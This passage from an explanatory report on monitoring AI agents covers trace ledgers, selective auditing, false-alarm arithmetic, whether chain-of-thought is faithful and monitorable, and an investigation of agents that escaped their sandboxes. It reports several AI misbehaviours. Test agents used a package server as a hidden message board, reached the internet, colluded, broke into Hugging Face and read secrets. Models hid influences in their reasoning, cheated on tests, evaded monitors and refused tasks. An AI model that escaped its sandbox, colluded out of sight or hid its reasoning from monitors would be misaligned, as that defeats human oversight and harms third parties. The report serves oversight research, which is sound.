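The ledger's cost advantage depends on the number of rules. Let w be the tokens needed to write a ledger, c the tokens needed to check one rule against it, and x the tokens needed to check one rule against the raw trace. For k rules checked separately, the ledger is cheaper when

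w + kc < kx, or k > w / (x − c)

On SHADE-Arena, w was about 31,900, c about 2,100 and x about 30,100, which gives k > 1.14. The ledger therefore uses slightly more tokens than rereading for one rule and fewer for two or more. For eight rules it takes about 49,000 tokens per run, compared with 241,000 for rereading. The saving mostly disappears if the company has all its rules ready at once. When Nagarajan and colleagues put ten rules into a single request, rereading was about as accurate as the ledger and used about as many tokens.

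There was no significant difference in accuracy between rereading and using the ledger when the smaller model listed the relevant actions before judging them. This suggests that much of the ledger's benefit comes from extracting the actions from a long text before judging them. But when rereading, the model would have to repeat that work for every rule.

### What a ledger leaves out

Like a compacted history, a ledger is a summary, so any fact the writer omits is missing from every later check. Nagarajan and colleagues looked at 611 actions that had a recipient, an amount or a file name. Prose ledgers kept that detail next to the action in 71% of cases, while ledgers with fixed sections did so in only 30%. In one example, a fixed-section ledger reduced ten purchases to a single line and lost the amount needed to apply a spending rule.

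Ledgers did worst where the evidence lay in long outputs. In 159 runs by agents that operate a computer, the prose ledger scored 0.770, compared with 0.896 for rereading, because the decisive details were in file contents and command results. The ledger also did worse on rules about message content, such as a ban on passing on someone's private information. In τ²-bench, where the customer can also use tools, the ledgers often failed to record whether the customer or the agent had acted, which caused most of the false alarms on one rule.

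For simple rules, a company may not need a model to write the record. If the log includes each tool call's arguments, a script can list the calls with their recipients and amounts. On τ-bench, such a list scored 0.963 on rules about single actions, compared with 0.938 for the ledger. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the text given to the ledger's writer omitted the tool calls in half the runs. On rules that combine facts, the list scored 0.496, no better than guessing, because it didn't include the user's request. A company that keeps only OpenTelemetry's default spans lacks the text that either method needs.

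Nagarajan and colleagues didn't test agents that try to mislead the ledger's writer. They advise organisations to keep the original traces and to have a person read them before any serious decision.

### Auditing only selected steps

A ledger helps with finished runs, but to stop a harmful action, a monitor has to judge it beforehand. Having a model judge every action is expensive, so in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) first screen actions with fixed rules. Some rules match a single action, such as a command that deletes files, and others match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. If a rule matches, the agent waits while an auditing model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, examines the action together with recent records from the same run.

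A match on such a sequence rule only triggers a closer look, whereas Schneider's two-state machine rejects the action. A needless look therefore uses some tokens and adds a short delay.

A second role for the model is to improve the rules. After each of five rounds on practice data, it studied the missed harmful runs and the false alarms, then proposed new rules and new instructions for the auditor. Zhang, Yang and Xu kept a revision only if it raised the score

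J = share of harmful runs flagged − share of safe runs flagged − 0.1 × (C / C₀)

where C is the average number of tokens used per run and C₀ is the number used by the original version. The last term penalises expensive audits, but only lightly.

The final test used 149 recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a collection of simulated workplace tasks. Of these, 81 were harmful and 68 were safe.

| Method | Harmful runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
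|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model audits every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Original rules select actions | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Improved rules select actions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

Compared with auditing everything, the improved rules cut token use by 69% but missed about nine more harmful runs in every 100. Ten harmful runs were flagged only by the full audit. In five, the rules never sent the important action to the auditor. Two of those actions were mouse clicks that the log identified only by an element's number, so no rule could have recognised what the agent had clicked. In the other five, the auditor received the relevant actions but underrated their severity. Better rules would therefore have fixed only half of the extra misses.

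Two features of the test make the figures less certain. Zhang, Yang and Xu used only runs on which a script and another model agreed about the outcome, which probably removed many of the hard cases. They also counted a run as flagged when the auditing model's provider refused to process the request. The cheaper method flagged 59 harmful runs, 14 of them only because of a refusal. Without those 14, its detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. Zhang, Yang and Xu recommend that companies treat refusals as alerts, but such an alert would not explain what the agent had done.

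The false-alarm rate is also unstable. The 5.9% in the table comes from four false alarms in 68 safe runs. On a separate validation set, the same rules and instructions produced false alarms on eight of 33 safe runs, or 24.2%. In two small simulations, all 20 attacks were flagged and none of the 20 harmless runs were, but the harmless runs rarely or never triggered the rules, so they were an easy test.

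### How false alarms build up within a run

A monitor that rarely misjudges a single call can still raise an alarm on many harmless runs, because each run gives it many chances to be wrong. Suppose it wrongly flags each call with probability q, and an alarm on any call counts as an alarm on the run. If the errors are independent, the probability that it flags a harmless run of n calls is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

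If a monitor wrongly flags each harmless call with probability q, independently of the others, it judges all n calls in a harmless run correctly with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 1%, this is about 14% for 15 calls and 63% for 100. To keep false alarms to 1% of 15-call runs, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one call in 1,500.

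Real errors are usually not independent. A model that misreads a rule may misjudge every call the rule applies to. If the errors within each run always occurred together, the monitor in the example would flag every call in 1% of harmless runs and no calls in the rest. However the errors are related, the share of harmless runs flagged must be between q and n × q, which is 1% to 15% here.

In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to check tool calls against written policies, then tested it on VIOLA, a collection of runs by teams of agents. The test covered 114 runs with 1,709 calls in total. The model checked each call and then reviewed its own alarms before any of them counted. It missed 18 of the 96 runs that broke a policy and flagged 12 of the 18 harmless ones.

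If the errors were independent and every run had 15 calls, a false-alarm rate of about 7% per call would flag two-thirds of the harmless runs. The formula helps explain the result, though Shang and colleagues present it only as an illustration. With only 18 harmless runs, the true share flagged could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 87%. Shang and colleagues had also used half of these runs to develop their method of feeding VIOLA's records to the model, so those runs weren't a fresh test of it.

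Their larger test shows the same effect in shorter runs. On simulated tasks from the same families as the training data, the model flagged 5.3% of compliant calls. These runs averaged just over three calls, and blocking every flagged call would have interrupted 12.5% of the harmless runs. On less familiar tasks, the model flagged 8.7% of compliant calls, and blocking them would have interrupted 17.8% of harmless runs.

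One remedy is to require more than one suspicious verdict before flagging a run. Zhang, Yang and Xu flagged a run if the auditor labeled one action malicious or three actions suspicious. Suppose the auditor wrongly labels 5% of harmless actions suspicious. In a run of 15 audited harmless actions with independent errors, the chance of at least one such verdict is about 54%, but the chance of at least three is under 4%. However, this rule can miss a leak that consists of a single email if the auditor labels that email only suspicious.

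In the experiment, the three-verdict rule worked better on the test runs than on the validation runs. Compared with counting only malicious verdicts, it added eight correct detections and one false alarm on the test runs, but two correct detections and five false alarms on the validation runs. The right threshold therefore depends on the kind of work the agents do and on how rare misuse is.

### Combining human and automated reading

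The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined 6,390 transcripts using human reviewers, simple programs and a language model. The transcripts came from nine models that had each attempted 71 cybersecurity puzzles ten times, and many were longer than 10,000 words. The institute wanted to know whether the test scores fairly measured what the models could do, so it looked more for faults in the tests and odd behaviour than for misuse.

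Its staff first read a sample of failed attempts at ten of the puzzles and noted anything unusual. Some models had refused to do the task. Others had given up after a while and asked the user for help or said the task was impossible. The staff then wrote programs that measured how common these patterns were by counting messages and tool calls and searching for typical phrases. Finally, they had GPT-4.1 read individual messages from some of the transcripts and mark those that meant the same as a given statement, such as "the task can't be solved with the information provided".

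The most important finding concerned a model the institute calls B4. About 30% of its transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages each. In these, 95% of the model's messages were versions of a refusal, which it usually entered through the tool for submitting answers. It called that tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The overall score simply counted these attempts as failures, which would have made the model look less capable than it may have been.

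None of the three methods would have been enough alone. A person recognised the refusals but couldn't tell from a small sample how widespread they were. Message counts helped find the strange transcripts but didn't show what was wrong with them. Combining the methods could also help detect misuse, if someone has seen an example or has an idea of what to search for. A leak that looks like ordinary work might not stand out in any count.

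The institute reports that scanning 90 long transcripts for one statement with a language model cost about £30, or roughly 33 pence per transcript. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts for one statement would cost around £2,100. GPT-4.1 gave more reliable results when it read single messages than when it read whole transcripts, but reading single messages can't detect harm that arises only from a combination of them. The staff checked only some of the scan results by hand, and the institute acknowledges that a statistical check would have been better.

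### How long people take and how often they agree

Even specialists read traces slowly. TRAIL's annotators took 30 to 40 minutes per trace. Who&When's three experts spent 84 hours on 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. At the pace of TRAIL's annotators, reading all of the institute's 6,390 transcripts would take 3,200 to 4,300 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person.

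In the earlier example, Kekatos and colleagues' general rules produced about 290 false alarms a day. By the same arithmetic, dismissing them at half an hour each would take about 18 people working eight-hour days. An alert that points to a particular step should take less time than a full diagnosis, so 18 is probably too high. But the estimate shows why it matters that a monitor can locate a problem as well as detect it.

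How well people agree depends on the question. One reviewer judged 100 of Shang and colleagues' test runs without seeing the existing labels, and matched them in 98. The reviewer only had to decide whether a run broke a stated policy, and earlier checks had removed cases that a script couldn't decide. The Who&When experts had to choose the most serious of several mistakes. They disagreed on some of the uncertain cases and settled them by discussion.

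Deshpande and colleagues also report high agreement among their annotators on a separate set of 63 traces. However, their labels were later criticized, and people can agree but still be wrong about where an error began.

None of these studies measures how accurately people detect misuse, because they score models against labels that people wrote or approved. To test human auditors, researchers would need runs in which they already know what the agent did, such as the attacked and harmless runs from AgentDojo. Auditors could read a mixture of these without knowing how many were attacked, and the researchers could record their misses, their false alarms and the time they took.

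## How far written reasoning explains an agent's actions

If an agent emails suppliers' bank details to an outside firm, the email could look identical whether the agent made a mistake or followed planted text. The agent's chain of thought may be the only record of why it sent the email. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about programming agents that cheat on tests. A log of an agent's commands and edits may reveal the cheating but not whether the agent knowingly exploited a weakness in the test.

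However, a model generates its reasoning word by word, like any other text, and nothing forces it to include everything that influenced the action.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps match the process that produced the answer. Researchers can't easily observe that process, so they mostly look for inconsistent behaviour. For example, a model may give the same answer to two opposite questions and justify it with a different argument each time.

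Monitorability is the extent to which a reader can detect a particular behaviour from the text. A company looking for misuse needs this more than it needs a complete account of the model's thinking. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines the benefit of reading the reasoning as

δ = α_CoT − α_Prompt

where α_Prompt is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees only the prompt, and α_CoT is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that also sees the chain of thought. Accuracy is a poor guide when misuse is rare. If 95% of runs are harmless, a monitor that calls every run harmless is already right 95% of the time, so δ can't exceed five percentage points.

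*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses two case studies to show that evidence for one of these properties doesn't establish the other. In one, models looked for security flaws in code. When the researchers suppressed an internal signal linked to a step in one model's written reasoning, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. This is some evidence that the written step reflected a real influence. Yet a jury of three other models, which saw the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, graded only 42% of the analyses correctly, less than the 53% it would have scored by calling every analysis correct.

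In the other case study, a monitor correctly identified when a hint had changed a model's answer, although seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. A simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the test doesn't show that the model's reasoning helped the monitor.

### Anthropic's hint experiments

Researchers at Anthropic published the best-known test of faithfulness in 2025. They gave multiple-choice questions from two academic collections to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Each model answered with and without a hint pointing to one option. If the model switched to that option, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the influence. They also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

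There were six kinds of hint. The user might suggest an answer, or the conversation might include an earlier answer supposedly from the model. A black square might mark the right option in a series of examples. The answer might also appear in data attached to the question, in leaked grading code, or in a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system.

Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. With further training that rewarded correct answers, models acknowledged hints modestly more often, but the improvement then levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

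Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so Anthropic's two figures don't describe reasoning models in general. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Someone who reads only the agent's answer would miss many influences that the reasoning mentions.

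A larger replication, *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, tested thirty models using an automated research system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. All the Claude models tested still followed hints, although Anthropic had written that recent models rarely or never did. All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of this gap arose because models solved a question unaided on the second attempt, which made the hint look influential when it wasn't. Excluding questions that a model could sometimes solve alone reduced the gap to 19 points.

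The replication couldn't reproduce the original DeepSeek-R1 figures. Claude 3 Opus and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 also judged the same reasoning quite differently, and there was no independent answer key to check them against. This makes it hard to compare mention rates from studies that used different judges.

### Why a mention rate is not a detection rate

The hint experiments estimate

P(reasoning mentions the hint | the hint changed the answer)

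but a company that wants to detect misuse needs to know

P(alarm | misuse) and P(alarm | no misuse).

A monitor can raise an alarm even if the model's written reasoning contains no admission. If a model fails to solve a problem and then suddenly produces the right answer, a careful reader may suspect that it got the answer from elsewhere.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, studied whether a model's written reasoning reveals its use of a clue in its August 2025 report *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. The researchers gave three models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, together with clues to the answers, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. A separate model, OpenAI's o3, then read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and judged whether the solver had used one. It caught 99.3% of the cases where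 the solver had, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of runs without a clue. It still caught about 99% when the clue was simple enough for the solver to understand without writing anything down, even though models often failed to mention such clues.

The test favoured the detector in some ways. METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues. The solver couldn't do the problems in the runs with clues but could do those in the runs without them, which may have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

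*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint test for a different reason. Treating every explanation that omits a hint as unfaithful assumes that a model's computation can be turned into a neat series of written steps. If it can't, some omissions are unavoidable. Omitting a hint also doesn't by itself make an explanation false.

### Testing the monitor directly

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published a broad set of monitorability tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three types. In an intervention test, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether the change affected the answer. In a process test, the monitor identifies the steps the model took to solve a problem that has only a few possible solutions. In an outcome test, the monitor predicts something the researchers can check, such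 as whether a programming agent cheated.

OpenAI summarises the results with a score called g-mean²:

g-mean² = share of positive cases caught × share of negative cases cleared

A monitor that judges 90% of cases correctly in each group scores 0.81. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half the cases at random scores 0.25. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026), leading models scored roughly 0.7 to 0.8 overall.

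*Truthgate* (2026) reports that in an earlier OpenAI study of two ways that programming agents cheated, monitoring the reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while monitoring only actions and outputs caught 60%. In the newer tests, a monitor that saw either the reasoning alone or the full record also did substantially better than one that saw only the actions. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in a different kind of model. Actions can be enough to detect obvious harm, such as the destruction of important data, but OpenAI considers them insufficient for telling deliberate underperformance from an honest mistake.

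Duzan and Stickland tested whether detection depends on how an influence reaches the model. They gave seven models an irrelevant detail that could change their decisions, such as criticism of an airline's labour practices when the task was to choose a flight. In one version, the user told the model to act on the detail and hide the reason. In another, the user mentioned it in passing. They told a monitor based on GPT-5 which detail to look for, but not whether it had changed the decision. The table shows how often the monitor detected the influence when the detail changed the decision.

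| Task | Told to use the detail and hide it | Mentioned in passing | In passing, with general guidance to focus on relevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two options | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Rating essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions with a pattern in the examples | 60% | 5% on average for six models, 75% for the seventh | Not tested |
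| Choosing a software library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

When models were instructed to hide something, they often revealed the instruction by discussing it in their reasoning. The guidance in the last column, which is the kind a developer might add to reduce bias, barely reduced the influence in the two-option task but made it much harder to detect.

An instruction planted in an invoice resembles the explicit instructions used in tests, so the agent's written reasoning might reveal it. An agent that approves an invoice to complete a total has received no such instruction, and its reasoning may describe the approval as an ordinary part of the work. High scores in tests with explicit instructions are therefore weak evidence that written reasoning would reveal this kind of misuse.

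### Longer reasoning and harder tasks

OpenAI found that models are generally easier to monitor when they write more, although length isn't the only factor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) used OpenAI's public tests on an experimental Google model and found it about as easy to monitor as the ordinary version, despite its shorter reasoning.

Task difficulty matters because a model can use an easy hint without writing anything about it. In *LLM CoTs remain monitorable*, Dhoot tested 11 models on questions they could usually answer correctly, adding hints that pointed to wrong answers. With simple hints, models chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose that answer when given no hint. With hints that required a calculation, the increase was at most about 5 points. Models that followed a difficult hint usually wrote out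 the calculation. Dhoot notes that the smaller increase could also mean that models couldn't work out the harder hints or were less willing to follow them.

Duzan and Stickland made their influences harder to use by splitting a fact into a chain of connected facts. In the two-option task, detection rose from 12% to 51% on the details they could split this way. For most models, six links were enough to make written reasoning necessary, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed 15. As models improve, tasks that once required written reasoning may no longer do so.

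Many harmful actions in office work, such as adding an attachment or approving an invoice, take very little planning, so the encouraging results on difficult tasks may not apply to the invoice run. Those results are more relevant to an agent that has to plan a long theft while doing its assigned work.

### Useful but fragile

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by about 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations, sets out the case for monitoring models' written reasoning. It argues that a model may write out its reasoning because it needs to or because it tends to. The need comes from the structure of the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. For each word, information passes through a fixed number of layers, and results from later layers can return to earlier ones only through the text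 the model has written. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the last, therefore has to pass through the chain of thought.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this argument has limits. Some of the reasoning must be in the text, but the harmful part may be missing, and people may not understand what the model writes. When a model doesn't need written reasoning, harmless-looking text is weak evidence that its behaviour is safe.

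Some researchers call monitorability fragile because developers could reduce it without intending to. Training that rewards only correct results may move the reasoning away from ordinary language. Rewarding reasoning for looking good may teach the model to write whatever earns the reward. *Truthgate* reports that in OpenAI's earlier study, too much training against the monitor led the model to hide its intent and keep cheating. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that flawed rewards can cause problems even in ordinary tasks. The affected models cheated in at least 59% of coding cases, and monitorability was low on all the tasks. In the coding cases, the monitor did better when the reasoning included a draft of the solution and worse when it shrank to a few uninformative phrases.

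A company can create similar pressure without any training. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that if a harness keeps retrying until the monitor raises no alarm, it selects for runs that get past the monitor.

Sceptics worry that readers will mistake plausible text for an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 out of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treat it as a way to interpret a model. The share was 38% among the papers on medical AI. A hospital or court that relied on such an explanation might never learn what actually influenced the decision.

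*Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* argues that known cases of unfaithfulness do little to weaken monitoring. A hidden influence may push a model towards one option at several points while its written reasoning stays plausible, but this wouldn't let the model carry out a complex harmful plan unnoticed. This argument addresses complex plans better than simple leaks. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) found that several leading models wrote readable and fairly complete reasoning on hard problems, but they didn't test models that were trying to evade oversight.

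An auditor shouldn't accept an agent's written reasoning as proof of why it sent bank details, but can use it as a lead. If the reasoning mentions an instruction in a particular invoice, the auditor can check that invoice first.

### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has since reported the kind of decline that Korbak and colleagues warned about. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests where nobody encouraged Astra to hide anything, monitors that read its reasoning did worse than they had with Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Monitors that saw the full record also generally did worse, while those that saw only actions did better. OpenAI attributes some of the improvement for actions to clearer final answers, but some of it came from the monitor's errors about Sol.

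Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning that left out or weakened the evidence, and Astra more often wrote almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer texts of similar length, the gap largely closed in three of the tests but remained in two others. In one of those two, which used health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave what looked like an independent justification in its reasoning.

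Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, though OpenAI has no current plans to let customers turn reasoning off. For texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it follows instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor. When testers told it to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

OpenAI stresses that its concerns about evasion come largely from such deliberate tests and that Astra behaves better overall. In a simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks, its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if that monitor reads the models' reasoning, as OpenAI's production monitor does, Astra could have received fewer flags partly because its reasoning reveals less.

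OpenAI is still investigating the causes. It is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training, and it doesn't think an architectural change explains Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were nevertheless alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation before writing a word. The experts mainly worried that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

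### Who can read the reasoning

The provider of a closed model can usually read far more of its reasoning than customers can. OpenAI's monitors read Astra's reasoning both in the company's own work and when customers use the model with tools. According to *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, all the GPT and Gemini models it tested, along with recent Claude models such as Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, provide only summaries. Codex also receives the encrypted block described earlier. Anyone who runs a model with publicly available weights can read its full reasoning.

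| What an outside auditor receives | What the auditor can still do | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | Look for stated intentions and compare them with tool calls | Any influence that the model didn't write down |
| A summary | Follow up the intentions that the summary includes | Exact wording, and possibly doubts, corrections and abandoned plans |
| An encrypted block | Keep it in case the provider agrees to decrypt it | All the content, so only actions, results and any summary remain |

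Li, Ma and colleagues point out that a summary may also add errors, by making the reasoning seem more coherent than it was or including unsupported claims. They leave measuring these effects to later work. Duzan and Stickland had only summaries for the Claude models, so they couldn't tell whether a missing influence was absent from the original reasoning or lost in the summary. A company auditing its own agent would have the same problem.

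Outside testers sometimes get special access to a model's reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's reasoning on two of its three days of testing. It could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for comparison when it measured how often Astra recognised that it was being tested. An auditor who cannot read one model's reasoning may therefore be unable to check whether its successor has become better or worse.

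Korbak and colleagues give one reason for a provider to withhold reasoning from users. If users could read all of it, the provider might face legal and reputational pressure to train the reasoning to look safe, which could make it less informative. Many of these researchers work for AI providers, but they were giving their own views and did not recommend either showing or withholding the reasoning. Their argument is weaker against confidential access for auditors, who can examine the raw text without the provider showing it to every user.

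## What incident investigations found

In summer 2026, OpenAI gave outside investigators confidential access of this kind after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked the agents to do it, and no outsider had planted an instruction. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team from METR and Redwood Research each reconstructed the intrusion from different records. With their accounts, the three questions about recording, understanding and acting can be applied to a real case.

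### The signals OpenAI had

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must find and exploit a flaw in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to cut it off from the internet and from other agents. The agents could install software through a shared package server, and they began using this server to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the behaviour began in training. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the disallowed internet access, but the report mentions no response.

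On 27 June, a security tool flagged scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The company had a record of the activity and the responders understood much of it, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. The responders may have found the activity less alarming because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software. They probably didn't know that agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before.

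Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked the server out. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken over the server. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt server with the known flaw blocked. But the leaders in charge of detection and response didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered, although the responders on 27 June had known about it.

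OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, after a repair that closed one route to the internet but didn't change what the agents were trying to do. Within about a day, agents had found another route, and they soon set up a new message board.

Agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to administrator access across several of the company's clusters (groups of computers managed together). Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

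OpenAI's security tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, this time about unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents took full control of one of OpenAI's machines and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

OpenAI linked the two incidents on 20 July by joining its records with Hugging Face's. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and, in its own investigation, had found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. By 20 July, 55 days had passed since 26 May and 23 since the alert on 27 June.

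OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Nearly everything known about these signals comes from OpenAI, because the outside investigation's scope excluded the incidents in training and the quality of OpenAI's response.

### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a combination of security alerts, which the company sorts with a language model, exposed the intrusion. The agents had spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this didn't happen reliably before.

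Hugging Face then had to analyse a record of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights that it could run on its own computers. It estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days. An organisation with a good record can therefore still be unable to analyse it in time if a model provider's filters block its requests.

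Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July. It groups about 17,600 actions, which ran from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, into about 6,280 clusters of related activity. According to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the actions (44%) took place on 11 July.

Much of this record came from outside Hugging Face. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's account of where it came from. The agents had taken over a computer environment belonging to another company's customer and used it as a base. While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that base and matched them with its own system logs. Without the retrieved logs, it would have known much less about what the agents were trying to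 do.

The total covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover, and nobody can tell from it how many are missing. The company retrieved only some of the logs from the outside base and could decipher most but not all of the scrambled material the agents had sent. It also had no access to the agents' reasoning or to the message board inside OpenAI. The timeline mostly refers to a single "agent", but investigators at OpenAI later counted about 700 that took part in the attack.

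Even the recovered actions were hard to interpret. Most of them failed, according to Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). An employee who worked on the timeline also told Fortune that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to the cloud service, they used a setting that only simulates the effect. A count of hostile commands would therefore greatly overstate the damage.

SANS, an organisation that trains security staff, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it couldn't tell leftover test code from real malware. The company had the files but couldn't work out what they were for, so it had to treat them as dangerous.

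### What the outside investigators could read

Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending each other more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

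The investigators had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. On their first visit, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection could have made the agents look more focused on Hugging Face than they were. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, including some from the first set.

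Wijk and colleagues checked how complete their collection of transcripts was by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it. Most transcripts had small gaps. The transcripts also didn't record when individual actions happened, so the investigators had to estimate the times.

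This check misses activity that left no message on the board. Agents also communicated elsewhere, though OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages on the package server.

The transcripts contained far too much text for three people to read. Many were several million tokens long. At 250 words a minute, and with four tokens to every three words, a person would need 50 hours to read a million tokens. Even if each of the 1,300 transcripts were only that long, reading them all would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

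The investigators therefore had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They estimate this used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although the total also covers work on the message board. The UK AI Security Institute's much simpler scan, described earlier, cost about 33 pence per transcript.

Wijk and colleagues report that these AI readers, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, were often unreliable. The readers made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and tended to accept an agent's own view of what it was doing. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it misled them. Investigators checked samples by hand but often had to rely on the summaries.

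The human investigators also made mistakes. They first thought that a name on the message board referred to a phase of a joint project. They didn't learn until their third visit that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. If they had stopped before then, they would have published a wrong account of how the agents were organised.

The investigators' independence had limits. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they indicate in the text. They also acknowledge that, when making judgement calls about the wording, they considered that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

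### What OpenAI found in its own runs

OpenAI had the widest access. It could examine both the attack and the training that had produced the models. It used language models to review the reasoning, actions and final outputs of millions of runs, and hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings.

The review found warning signs that predated the alerts. In training runs that contributed to the main model in the attack, cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common over time. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

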